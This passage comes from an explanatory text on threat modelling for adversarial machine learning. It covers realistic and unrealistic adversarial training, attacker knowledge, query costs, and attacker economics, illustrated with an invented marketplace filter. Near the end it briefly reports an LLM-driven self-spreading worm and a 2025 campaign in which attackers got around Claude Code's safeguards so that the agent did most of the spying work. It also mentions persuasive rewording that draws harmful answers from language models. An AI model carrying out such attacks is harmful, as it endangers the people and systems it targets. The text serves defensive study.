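Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the matching rules. The reverse holds if the attacker can produce every permitted feature change by altering the real object, which is roughly true for image files and false for programs. A defender can therefore rule out real attacks by searching the feature space, but only if the rules permit everything a real attacker can do and the search is thorough. A search limited to a small norm budget doesn't meet the first condition whenever real alterations are large.

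### Does training on unrealistic attacks protect against realistic ones?

Adversarial training needs many altered inputs, and realistic ones take a lot of computation to generate. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured how much, then tested whether an unrealistic attack that needs less computation could replace a realistic one in training. They used three domains and seven datasets.

| Domain | Unrealistic attack (seconds per example) | Realistic attack (seconds per example) |
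|---|---|---|
| Text, 3 datasets | DeepWordBug, which changes letters (0.15) | TextFooler (0.70) and PWWS (0.57), which substitute synonyms |
| Botnet traffic, 3 datasets | PGD (0.12) | FENCE (0.95) |
| Windows malware, 1 dataset | PGD (0.002) and MoEvA2 (36) | AIMED, which alters the program file (45.3) |

The realistic attacks took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long as the fastest attack in the same domain. Those times don't include the engineering work the attacks require. AIMED, for instance, has to run each altered program in an isolated machine to check that it still works.

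In each domain, the researchers trained one model on examples from the unrealistic attack and another on the same number of realistic examples, then tested both against realistic attacks. The table gives each model's robust accuracy. The last column gives the improvement from unrealistic training as a fraction of the improvement from realistic training.

| Data, and the attack used for testing | Ordinary training | Unrealistic training | Realistic training | Share of the gain |
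|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, TextFooler | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% | 31% |
| Film reviews, PWWS | 12.22% | 19.57% | 27.51% | 48% |
| Offensive tweets, TextFooler | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% | 24% |
| Offensive tweets, PWWS | 18.45% | 28.01% | 44.95% | 36% |
| News topics, TextFooler | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% | 12% |
| News topics, PWWS | 32.37% | 39.87% | 45.72% | 56% |
| Neris botnet, FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
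| Rbot botnet, FENCE | 84.85% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet, FENCE | 70.84% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware, AIMED | 76.25% | 76.83% (PGD) | 95.24% | 3% |

For text, training on DeepWordBug, which takes less compute, gave partial protection. The realistic training used only TextFooler but also protected against PWWS, another synonym attack. The researchers call DeepWordBug unrealistic because its output fails ordinary standards of grammar and spelling. A proofreading service caught 87.4% of its successful examples, compared with 7.31% of TextFooler's. But spammers misspell words too, so swapped letters may be the more realistic attack on a spam filter.

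For botnets, PGD protected the detectors completely, even though none of its examples could exist as traffic. It also reduced ordinary performance less than FENCE did. On the Virut data, the detector's score for ranking botnet traffic above normal traffic (50 is guessing, 100 is perfect) fell from 79.96 to 78.75 with PGD and to 71.91 with FENCE. The Rbot result is weaker evidence than it appears, because that detector scored only 63.52 before any attack.

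For malware, PGD added about half a percentage point. MoEvA2, which follows written rules about program files, left the detector slightly worse off at 75.75% and took 36 seconds per example, nearly as long as AIMED. The PGD comparison is weakened because the detector was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that has no gradient, so the researchers had to compute the PGD examples on a separate neural network. But MoEvA2 also failed to help, even though it doesn't need gradients.

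Generating more unrealistic examples didn't help. Four times as much training on DeepWordBug never matched TextFooler, and raising the number of malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no visible difference. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if unrealistic examples bring no improvement on a small scale, generating more will never help. The lack of improvement from a fourfold increase is weak evidence for such a general claim, but it is a good reason to stop generating more.

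### Direction and size of the change

To explain these differences, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the changes that the attacks make to the same original. Cosine similarity measures whether two changes point the same way: it is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. If one attack changes two features by (3, 4) and another by (4, 3), their similarity is 0.96. For size, the researchers defined

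Aggressiveness is the distance from the original input to the altered input, divided by the distance from the original input to the nearest real example of the class the attacker wants.

| Domain | Cosine similarity to the realistic attack | Aggressiveness, unrealistic | Aggressiveness, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text (2 datasets) | 0.89 and 0.92 | 0.90 and 0.78 | 0.84 and 0.80 |
| Botnets (3 datasets) | 0.88, 0.97 and 0.90 | 0.12, 0.06 and 0.13 | 0.49, 0.09 and 0.54 |
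| Malware | 0.39 | 0.01 to 0.02 | 42.26 |

They argue that unrealistic examples help when they change the features in about the same direction as realistic ones and by about the same amount. In the botnet data, the realistic and unrealistic attacks also made their largest change to the same feature, the bytes sent from port 443. In the malware data, the two attacks' changes differed in direction and differed enormously in size.

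The malware result fits this account well, but the text and botnet results fit it less neatly. Text and botnets have almost the same cosine similarities, and the sizes match better for text, yet unrealistic training gave full protection only for botnets. To explain the text result, the researchers also measured how spread out the examples were. TextFooler's altered versions of positive film reviews were about 72% more spread out than DeepWordBug's, so DeepWordBug left more of the space uncovered. This explanation is plausible, but they chose it after seeing the results. The three domains also used different models and training methods, and nobody varied direction or size while holding the rest constant.

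AIMED's average of 42.26 may also be misleading. The published table gives AIMED a standard deviation of 0 and MoEvA2 one of 629.34, which is impossible given MoEvA2's average of 0.02 over some 1,500 files. The two standard deviations were probably swapped. If so, a few extreme files account for much of AIMED's average, and a typical AIMED change may be far smaller.

### Later tests of the same question

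Two later studies of Windows malware also found that gradient-based training gave little protection. *How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) studied a commercial antivirus product's model, which reads a report of what a program did when run in an isolated machine. With a limit of 1,000 changes, the attacker succeeded 73.8% of the time against the original model and 72.2% after gradient-based training. After training on changes that a real program could cause, the attacker never succeeded within that limit, and succeeded only 1.6% of the time with 2,000 changes.

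*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) tests a detector that turns each program file into an image and adapts to new malware every month. The realistic attack, MalGuise, rearranges a program's flow without changing what the program does. It evaded the undefended detector 12.9% of the time. Against six versions trained on projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks, it succeeded 10.2% to 15.0% of the time, but monthly results varied too much for these differences to mean much. Training on real altered programs from the newest month cut the evasion rate to 5.1% and barely changed ordinary detection, which was 70.0% compared with 70.3%.

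PGD still succeeded every time against that version. Li and colleagues treat this as a serious gap and advise defenders to choose according to the attack they expect. But PGD changes pixels throughout the image, and therefore bytes throughout the program, which would then almost certainly not run. For a defender whose attackers must submit working malware, the 5.1% matters far more. This time the realistic method also took about as long as PGD, at 0.76 hours a month on the researchers' equipment compared with 0.71 to 1.08. Attacking the older training programs as well gave an evasion rate of 3.2%, but it raised the time to 18.40 hours and cut ordinary detection to 31.3%.

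*Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024) provides a strong counter-example. The researchers trained detectors on files whose bytes they had changed without keeping the programs usable. An earlier version of this method had worked poorly, so they made the changes more like those of real attacks and discouraged the model from relying on a few bytes. Compared with training on altered programs that still worked, the new method used 91% less computation and produced detectors that were on average 54% more robust. Its speed is a large advantage because two of the realistic attacks take about 8 and 15 minutes per example.

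These results conflict only if an object must work to be "realistic". A model in training never runs the program, so a broken file can serve as an example if its features change as they would in a real attack. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues relied on the same fact. Rebuilding and running a program after every change would have taken them about seven years, so they edited the reports directly, which took 45 hours. They allowed only edits that a working program could cause, so the attack could add entries of any kind and replace most of them, but not remove any. Training on a weaker version of the real attack can also help. CPS-VO's project report *Securing Safety-Critical Machine Learning Algorithms* (2023) says that training on lower-effort versions usually helped and in the best case cut an attack's success rate from 90% to 5%.

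Realistic examples can still cover too little of what an attacker can do. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks that transplant the same pieces of harmless code into Android malware. One picks pieces by a fixed, greedy procedure, and the other learns a varied strategy. Detectors trained against the greedy attack still let the learned one through 62.4% of the time, while those trained against the learned attack let it through 9.9% of the time and the greedy one 16.3%. Against detectors trained with only half of the available pieces, the learned attack succeeded 8.7% of the time using that half and 91.3% using the full set. Detectors may therefore offer almost no protection against transformations that the defender leaves out of the threat model.

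Language models show a similar pattern. They convert text into lists of numbers called embeddings, and an attack can shift those numbers directly with little compute, though the shifted numbers usually don't correspond to any text. *MixAT* (2025) reports that one model trained against this attack still gave harmful answers to 25% of requests reworded to be persuasive, and to 67.5% when an attacker could try several methods on each. Training on reworded requests alone reduced the 25% to 2.5%, but the figure for several methods rose to 77.5%. That figure fell to 15% when training applied the embedding attack to reworded requests, so that it started from realistic text.

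### When a cheap substitute is acceptable

A cheap attack is acceptable for training if it delivers most of the protection that realistic training would, measured on realistic attacks that nobody used for training. Similar direction and size are a reason to try it, but the text results show that they don't guarantee success. The defender has to measure the protection, and a small sample of realistic attacks is enough for a first check:

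1. Collect a few hundred realistic altered objects that meet the four conditions, and set half of them aside.
2. Train one model normally, one on the cheap attack and one on the realistic examples that were not set aside.
3. Adjust all three to the same rate of false alarms, since a model can catch more attacks simply by flagging more of everything.
4. Test them on the objects set aside, and calculate the cheap attack's share of the gain.
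5. Repeat the test with a kind of alteration that none of the models has met.

Suppose the marketplace's staff take 200 photographs of banned goods in various disguises and set 100 aside. They also try a substitute of their own, in which a program pastes pictures of towels and hands over old photographs of knives. With each filter adjusted to flag 1% of permitted goods, the invented results are:

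| Training | Disguised goods caught, out of 100 | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs only | 60 | – |
| Small computed pixel changes | 62 | 9% |
| Pasted towels and hands | 78 | 82% |
| Real disguised photographs | 82 | 100% |

The staff should drop the pixel changes. The pasted towels are good enough, because two equally good filters could easily differ by four photographs out of 100, and a program can paste thousands of towels in the time it takes to photograph one knife. Before using the pasted-towel filter, the staff should check how often it wrongly flags listings for actual towels, because an overall false-alarm rate of 1% could hide a much higher rate on those listings.

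An easy-to-run attack needs a different standard when the defender uses it to measure robustness. If the attack succeeds, the defender still has to show that a real object could produce the same features. A failed attack is reassuring only if its rules allow everything a real attacker can do. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a malware-detection contest that scores attacks on features and attacks on real apps in separate tracks, so the two aren't confused. The marketplace can likewise report its filter's accuracy under small pixel changes separately from the number of disguised photographs the filter catches.

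## Stating what the attacker knows and how many attempts it gets

A seller on the invented marketplace can photograph a knife in many ways, but has to find a photograph that the filter passes. The difficulty depends on what the seller knows about the system and how many attempts the seller gets. Many papers describe the attacker's knowledge as "white-box" or "black-box" and the attempts as a single query count. These descriptions leave out details that a defender needs to record.

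### Why "white-box" and "black-box" mislead

Apruzzese and colleagues compared how papers on evasion attacks define terms such as "white-box" and "black-box", and found that the definitions conflict. In one paper, a white-box attacker knows the model's design, parameters and training data. In another, the white-box attacker doesn't have the training data, and a third paper calls nearly the same attacker "gray-box". One black-box attacker knows nothing about the model and has no similar data, while another already has working models for the same task. An attack that works for the second may be hopeless for the first, though both are called black-box.

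The papers also tend to overlook what the box contains, which is often the model without the system around it. The term "access" is just as vague. One paper describes its attacker in a single sentence as having both "no access" to the model and "API access" to it, apparently meaning that the attacker can send inputs to the model but can't see its internals.

Apruzzese and colleagues recommend stating whether the attacker has perfect, limited or zero knowledge of each component, which avoids these conflicts. They treat the attacker's general expertise separately. A defender should assume that even a phisher who knows nothing about the detector is an expert in web pages.

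Describing the attacker's knowledge as "limited" needs further detail, especially for transfer attacks. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) examines whether the attacker's substitute model matches the real one in the source of its training data, its design and the balance between its classes. This gives eight cases, and an attacker usually can't tell which one applies. The researchers collected separate sets of images from Google and Bing for three simple tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, and ran about 13,000 tests. Mismatches of each kind made the attacks noticeably less effective. Simple image obfuscation, which requires no substitute model, was an effective alternative.

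For the invented marketplace's photo filter, the staff might write:

| Part of the filter | Seller's knowledge | How a seller could learn more |
|---|---|---|
| List of banned goods | Perfect | The site publishes it |
| Shrinking step | Limited | Try common image sizes |
| Model design | Limited | Guess that the staff adapted a popular public model |
| Training photographs | Limited | Collect similar pictures from the site |
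| Balance of banned and permitted goods in training | Zero | Guess |
| Parameters | Zero | Extract them if the phone app contains a copy |
| Score for a photograph | Zero | Find an error message that reveals it |

### How far to rely on secrecy

Under Kerckhoffs' principle, the staff would assume that sellers know nearly everything in this table, and would keep secret only what is easy to replace. Employees change jobs, apps contain copies of models, and an attacker who learns a secret has no reason to tell the defender.

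In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) agree that security should not depend on unrealistic secrecy. But they warn that assuming the attacker knows the algorithm, the features and all the training data can make an assessment too pessimistic. They prefer to estimate what an attacker could realistically know and measure how much it helps. In one of their experiments, the attacker tries to make a spam filter block a particular legitimate email by sending messages that the filter later trains on. The attack would be strongest if the attacker knew the email's exact wording, but they instead gave the attacker a 50% chance of guessing each word correctly.

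A reviewer of the paper by Apruzzese and colleagues suggested that it is reasonable to claim a defence withstands attackers who can only send queries, but not to rely on a defence that works only because attackers don't know what the defender is doing. Apruzzese and colleagues accepted this but added that a defence against attackers with limited knowledge is still valuable if those are the attackers a system is likely to face.

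Network intrusion detection is a good test of this view because outsiders know little about the detector. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) consider transfer attacks and blind changes to the traffic more practical than query attacks, because outsiders can't see the detector's output. An attacker's knowledge of the detector can also go out of date. In the paper's experiments, regular retraining on new data reduced the effect of attacks even without adversarial training.

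In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, from May 2026, the same two researchers still give the attacker perfect knowledge. They call this deliberately generous, since a defence that withstands such an attacker should do even better in practice. They tested about 2,200 configurations and found that small networks resisted best. At the largest perturbation budget, attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time against a network with one hidden layer and 30 input features, but more than half the time against deeper networks with adversarial training.

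The test gives the attacker less of an advantage than it appears to. The researchers attribute part of the small network's advantage to gradient masking, in which the model's gradients give an attack little useful direction. All three of their attacks follow gradients, so masking hinders all three. An intruder who makes blind changes doesn't need gradients, and the paper doesn't measure how well that intruder would do. Giving the attacker perfect knowledge makes a test cautious only if the attack uses that knowledge well, which is why testers design adaptive attacks for the specific defence they are testing.

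### A public component in Gmail's malware defences

Gmail checks attachments for malware in stages. A fast check looks for known signatures, then file-type detectors identify the file's type and send it to a suitable scanner, such as one for PDFs. One of these detectors, a neural network called Magika, is open source. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, found that the public copy had the same parameters as the one in Gmail. An attacker could therefore have perfect knowledge of Magika while knowing almost nothing about the scanners behind it.

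This was useful to an attacker because malware that reaches the wrong scanner is more likely to get through. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. The researchers used gradients to choose which of these bytes to change, leaving alone any that the file needed to work. Across seven common file types, changing 13 bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time. The researchers had perfect knowledge of the model and attacked it directly rather than using a transfer attack.

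The 90% figure applies to Magika alone. Gmail blocks files ending in .exe and appears to send files ending in .pdf to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's output, so the researchers had to remove the file extension. They also chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed. That one file reached another of their accounts, which shows that the attack could get through Gmail but not how often it would.

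The researchers then looked for a way to protect Gmail while leaving Magika public. They first retrained the private model from a different random starting point, which forced the attacker to use a transfer attack. With one substitute model, changing 10 bytes succeeded only 35% of the time. But an attacker can train more substitutes and search for changes that fool all of them. With enough substitutes, this worked almost as well as the direct attack.

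Other defences had similar weaknesses. Secretly shifting which bytes the model reads helped until the attacker trained thousands of substitute models, which raised the attack's success rate above 90%. An attacker could reduce this work by sending test files to find out roughly where the model was reading. Adversarial training protected the model only against attacks that changed no more bytes than the training examples did. Training against 15-byte changes also reduced accuracy on unmodified files from 99% to below 90%.

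A secret key worked much better. The system now scrambles the bytes in blocks of 16 before the model reads them, using one round of AES encryption. Full AES uses at least ten rounds, which would destroy the patterns the model needs. Even an attacker who trained 512 substitute models with other keys had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google has put this defence into production, and it adds less than a microsecond per file.

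This is close to what Kerckhoffs recommended, because the attacker can know the method and still lack the key. But the key is harder to replace than a password, because the model learned from bytes scrambled with that key, so a new key requires a new model. The defence also targets only transfer attacks, and Nasr and colleagues report that an attacker who can directly attack the protected model does better. They also acknowledge that the number of changed bytes is an imperfect measure of effort, since a malware author can often change more than 50 if necessary.

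### Which secrets are worth keeping

*Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) measures how much protection a detector loses when attackers learn about particular components. The researchers built a detector based on what is known about commercial products. It first compares a program with 236 signatures, which are patterns found in known malware. A model then examines the file and, if necessary, another model examines what the program does in an emulator.

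The researchers altered 700 malicious programs under four assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. In the standard version of the system, the signatures stopped these shares of the attacks:

| What the attacker knows | Attacks stopped by signatures |
|---|---|
| Neither the signatures nor the file model | About 75% |
| The signatures | About 25% |
| The file model | About 75% |
| Both | About 25% |

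This layer lost about two-thirds of its protection when the attacker knew the signatures, but very little when the attacker knew the file model's parameters, which many papers would call white-box knowledge. An attacker could realistically learn the signatures, because security products often store them on the customer's own computer. The later layers can still catch some of what the signatures miss, so the whole system loses a smaller share of its protection than this layer does.

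Other facts are hardly worth hiding. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied what an attacker gains by learning only whether a model is "defended", meaning that its developers built it to resist small perturbations. They ran nine transfer attacks in experiments with 181 models. Attackers generally did best when their substitute matched the target in this respect. For one attack on ImageNet photographs, the target models' average error rates were:

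| Attacker's substitute | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A defender who has to announce the choice should use a defended model. The attacker will then use a defended substitute, and the error rate will be 36.41%. A defender who can keep the choice secret does slightly better by choosing at random. If the defender uses an undefended model with probability q, the attacker's two options are equally good when

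> 58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q).

This gives q = 0.215 and an error rate of 36.07%, so secrecy is worth 0.34 percentage points.

Secrecy helped in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points, and made no difference in the other seven. Fenaux and colleagues are right to conclude that transparency can conflict with security, but the effect is tiny, because an attacker who assumes the model is defended loses very little. To gain even the 0.34 points, the defender would have to use an undefended model about a fifth of the time.

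In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the best transfer attack using an undefended substitute raised the error rate of defended models by 4.61 points, while the best using a defended substitute raised it by 17.19 points. Earlier evaluations of transfer attacks had used only undefended substitutes. A defender who tests only that way could therefore badly underestimate the risk.

The marketplace's staff can test each of their secrets twice, once with an attacker who doesn't know it and once with one who does. If the results are similar, the staff needn't spend much effort on hiding the secret. If the results differ greatly, the staff should work out in advance how they would notice a leak and how quickly they could replace the secret.

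### Query budgets and repeated attempts

A query budget is the number of queries an attacker can send before giving up or being stopped. How much those queries help depends on what the system returns. A seller who sees the filter's score fall from 0.93 to 0.88 knows that the last change helped, but one who sees only that the site held the listing knows only that the change wasn't enough. elShehaby and Matrawy call attacks that use scores "score-based" and those that use only the final decision "decision-based".

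The simplest attacker learns nothing from a rejection and just tries another photograph, as in a test set attack. With the formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − e)^k, a seller's chance of getting at least one photograph through is:

| Filter's miss rate | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 40% | 92% |
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 7% | 22% | 72% |
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 39% |

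Reducing the limit from ten attempts to three lowers the chance that at least one attempt succeeds from 40% to 14%. To get the same reduction while allowing ten attempts, the staff would have to cut the miss rate from 5% to about 1.5%, which would probably be much harder. But the limit has to apply to each person rather than each account, because a seller with four accounts and three attempts on each has 12 attempts and a 46% chance.

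These figures assume that each photograph has an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, but some goods are harder to recognise than others. Suppose that the filter misses 1% of photographs for nine-tenths of banned items and 41% for the rest. The average miss rate is still 5%, but a seller with a randomly chosen item now has an 11% chance of getting at least one photograph through in three attempts and a 19% chance in ten. In the extreme case where every photograph of an item gets the same result, the chance stays at 5% however often the seller tries.

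Correlation therefore makes repeated attempts less useful for the average seller but makes a weakness easier to exploit. A seller with one of the hard-to-recognise items has a better than 99% chance of success within ten attempts, and can expect similar items to get through later. The staff can measure this by taking ten varied photographs of each of several dozen banned items and counting the items with at least one miss. Pooling the photographs would give the average miss rate but hide the differences between items.

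Sellers who learn from their failures can also do better than the independent formula predicts. If a seller's chance rises from 5% on the first attempt to 10% on the second and 20% on the third, the chance of at least one success is 32% instead of 14%. Fifty sellers with three independent attempts each are almost certain to have at least one success between them. If they share the successful trick and it works for other people's goods, limiting each seller's attempts gives little protection.

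Slow responses also limit queries, though perhaps less than researchers assume. Ponte and colleagues didn't try query attacks on their whole system because each query could take several seconds. At four to eight seconds each, 500 queries would take about half an hour to just over an hour. A criminal with one program to disguise could wait that long, even though repeating the attack for 700 programs and dozens of versions of the system would be impractical in an experiment.

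### Queries that trigger an alarm

Most papers on query attacks count every query equally. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, object that this makes little sense for a system that looks for harmful content. A query that the system flags may lead it to slow down or suspend the account, while one that passes costs the attacker very little. If n₀ queries pass and the system flags n₁, a better measure is

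> cost = c₀n₀ + c₁n₁,

where c₁, the cost of a flagged query, is much larger than c₀.

They found that existing decision-based attacks send so many queries that get flagged that they would probably fail against a real security system. Their own attacks reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, which would bring 1,000 flags down to between 137 and 667, though some needed far more queries in total. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critical review of evasion research, welcomes this progress but notes that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender.

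A knife seller could make the same trade without any computation. Suppose the filter flags any photograph in which a towel covers too little of the knife, and the seller wants to find the threshold to the nearest 1%. Halving the range each time would take about seven uploads, but the filter might flag several of them. Starting with a fully covered knife and uncovering 1% at a time might take 100 uploads but would produce only one flag. Staff who count only flags would hardly notice this slower search, so they should also look for long runs of nearly identical photographs that pass.

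If the marketplace closes an account after three flagged photographs of banned goods, a seller who simply keeps trying has a 14% chance of getting one accepted first. Staff should count only flags that a reviewer has confirmed, because an honest seller who uploads 300 permitted photographs will receive three false flags on average.

### The work behind a query

A query count omits the attacker's labour, even if it separates flagged queries from the rest. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Each detector returned a probability that the page was phishing, which the teams had to bring below 0.1. Four teams succeeded with every page against every detector, and the organisers ranked them by number of queries.

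| Place | Queries | Day of last submission | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | 42 | Expert editing by two people |
| 2nd | 343 | 41 | Expert editing |
| 3rd | 608 | 12 | Expert editing by one person |
| 4th | 9,982 | 42 | Probably automated |

Checking all ten pages against all seven detectors once takes 70 queries, so the winners used fewer queries than five full checks would take. They used about half as many as the third-placed contestant but may have done far more work. Two people for 42 days is 84 person-days, seven times the 12 for the third-placed contestant, who worked alone. The real difference may be smaller, because nobody recorded the hours and the winners said they had waited to see how others did. The fourth-placed team sent over 30 times as many queries as the winners but may have done little work by hand.

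The scoring also influenced how the teams attacked. The winners said they had first considered using queries to build copies of the detectors, which takes many queries but probably less human effort. They chose careful editing after seeing how few queries the leading team had used. A strict upload limit could have a similar effect on the marketplace's sellers. Some would give up, but others would study which listings stay online, practise on a substitute filter or buy advice from successful sellers before using their first attempt.

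## Weighing the attacker's costs and the defender's

A seller facing a strict upload limit can still open more accounts or buy advice, but both cost money, and a seller who expects to lose money will probably not bother. Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models to include such costs. They start from the principle that an attacker with enough resources can always succeed. A defence therefore works by making attacks take more time and equipment, or by making the consequences of failure worse, such as getting caught.

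### From costs to a decision

The marketplace's earlier ranking of attackers rated likelihood and damage with words such as "high" and "low". A cost-driven assessment assigns them amounts of money, even rough ones, and counts the attacker's failed attempts as well as the successes. The risk is then the expected number of successes multiplied by the damage from each, which can be much larger than the attacker's gain.

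The last step is to compare the cost of a defence with the risk it would remove. Apruzzese and colleagues include the costs of building, regularly testing, maintaining and running the defence. The comparison should also include the inconvenience to honest users.

### Why many possible attacks never happen

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, try to explain why most internet users escape harm. About two billion people were online at the time, and most ignored most security advice. Yet estimates suggest that fewer than 5% had an account hijacked in a given year. If attackers always found each person's weakest point, that share should have been far higher.

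Their explanation is that attackers who work in bulk pay for their failures as well as their successes. Suppose an attacker targets N people at a total cost of C. Person i falls for the attack with probability pᵢ and is then worth Gᵢ to the attacker, but there is a chance s that a bank or other provider blocks the fraud. The attack pays only if

> (1 − s) × (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + p_N G_N) > C.

Attacking people who use their dog's name as their bank password can cost more than it earns, even if each victim looks easy. Suppose that only 1% of people choose such a password, and that an attacker can automatically find the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. The attack then opens one account for every million people. If that account holds $100 and 100 attackers have the same idea, they all get into the same account and their average share is one dollar, far less than it costs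 to look up a million people's dogs.

The careless customer is safe because most other people are careful, or careless in some other way, and the attacker can't tell in advance who is vulnerable. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) calculates how hard it is to pick out the profitable victims. If one person in 10,000 is a profitable victim and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts, the attacker must find a visible trait 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. For comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it, even after decades of research.

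Herley uses the attacker's costs and likely returns to decide which attacks to neglect. Everyone needs protection from attacks that cost little more to send to a million people than to a thousand, such as phishing emails. Attacks that take effort for each victim are candidates for neglect, especially if profitable victims are rare or hard to recognise, or if the attacker would struggle to turn access into money. A stolen bank password, for example, is worth little without someone to receive the transfer and pass it on before the bank reverses it.

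The percentages in the dog example are illustrative, and neither paper tests the explanation against attackers' accounts. The explanation also applies only partly to a machine-learning system. Bank customers protect one another by having different weaknesses, but all sellers on the marketplace face the same filter, so a trick that works for one may work for thousands. The sellers also don't need to search for victims, though they still have to make a profit on average.

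### The price of a banned listing

Suppose that an account on the invented marketplace costs a seller 5 dollars, for instance because the site requires a new phone number. The seller spends 2 dollars' worth of labour on each account, and a successful listing earns 40 dollars after the cost of the goods. The seller stops after one success, and the site closes the account once the seller has used up the permitted attempts. With a 5% miss rate and independent attempts, the average results per account are:

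| Attempts allowed | Average earnings | Profit with labour at $2.00 | Profit with labour at $0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | −$5.00 | −$3.10 |
| 2 | $3.90 | −$3.10 | −$1.20 |
| 3 | $5.70 | −$1.30 | +$0.60 |
| 10 | $16.05 | +$9.05 | +$10.95 |

With three attempts, the seller earns 5.70 dollars on average and spends 7 dollars, so the attack loses money. If an AI agent cuts the labour cost to 0.10 dollars, the total cost falls to 5.10 dollars and the attack becomes profitable. The average profit is only 60 cents per account, but an agent can run thousands of accounts. Limiting each account to two attempts reduces average earnings to 3.90 dollars, so the attack loses money again.

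The staff have other ways to get the same result. With three attempts allowed, they could reduce the filter's miss rate from 5% to just under 4.4%, or raise the cost of an account by slightly more than 60 cents. Herley suggests small charges as a defence because attackers who rely on volume can't afford a charge on every attempt. The marketplace could take a deposit and return it after a seller's first few honest sales.

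None of these changes would deter every seller. If labour costs 0.10 dollars, someone whose goods earn more than 102 dollars makes a profit even with a single attempt per account. The filter's miss rate also varies between items. In the earlier example, the filter missed 1% of photographs for nine-tenths of banned items and 41% for the rest. With three attempts, a seller with a randomly chosen item would earn only 4.25 dollars and lose money even with an agent's help. But a seller with a hard-to-recognise item would earn about 32 dollars, or 26 with two attempts. Unlike the attacker looking for dogs' names, this seller can learn which goods are profitable by seeing which listings stay online. The staff would have to improve the filter on those items, because a limit on attempts would hardly affect the people selling them.

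The defender's losses also belong in the calculation. Suppose that sellers open 1,000 such accounts a month and that each banned listing that gets through does 200 dollars of damage to the marketplace. With three attempts per account, about 143 listings get through, and the damage is about 28,500 dollars a month. With two attempts, the damage falls to about 19,500 dollars even if no seller gives up, a saving of 9,000. If every seller gives up, the marketplace saves the full 28,500.

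If the stricter limit costs 6,000 dollars a month, mostly for handling appeals from honest sellers whose accounts the site closed by mistake, it is worthwhile whatever the dishonest sellers do. If it cost 15,000, the decision would depend on how many dishonest sellers notice that they are losing money and stop. The staff know much less about that than about the filter's miss rate, so they should try the limit on some new accounts first.

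### How AI agents change the costs

Labour is the cost that AI agents reduce most directly. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that a shortage of skilled people has long forced attackers to choose between concentrating on a few valuable targets and sending the same automated attack to thousands. An agent can tailor an attack to each target, and each attempt costs so little that the attacker can profit from a low success rate. Herley's earlier conclusion, in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, that only a tiny fraction of users will ever face an attack that takes effort for each victim relied on the old cost of labour.

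Zhuo and colleagues published their argument in February 2026 without measuring any attacker's costs. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues report an experiment that provides more direct evidence. They built a worm, a program that copies itself between computers, and gave it an openly available language model to plan its attacks. Older worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so defenders can stop them by repairing a fixed set of flaws. The new worm worked out a different attack for each machine.

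The researchers released the worm 15 times on an isolated test network of 33 machines and let it run for seven days each time. On average it copied itself to 20.4 machines, or 61.8% of the network. Only 44% of its attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, but when one copy failed on a machine, others kept trying. Because the worm is designed to run its model on the computers it takes over, the attacker pays nothing extra for each new infection.

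The spread would probably be slower on a real company's network, because every target machine in the experiments had at least one flaw that the worm could exploit, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. In the main experiments, the researchers also ran the language model on their own shared equipment. In a separate test, the worm installed the model on a captured machine and started a new copy there in 22 of 32 attempts. The zero cost covers only the infection. The attacker still has to build the worm and find a way to make money from the captured machines, which Herley considers the harder part.

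Attackers have already used an agent to save labour. Guan and colleagues cite a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. The attackers got around the safeguards of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which then carried out 80–90% of the work. People had to step in at only four to six decision points. These figures don't show what the campaign cost or whether a criminal could have made money in the same way.

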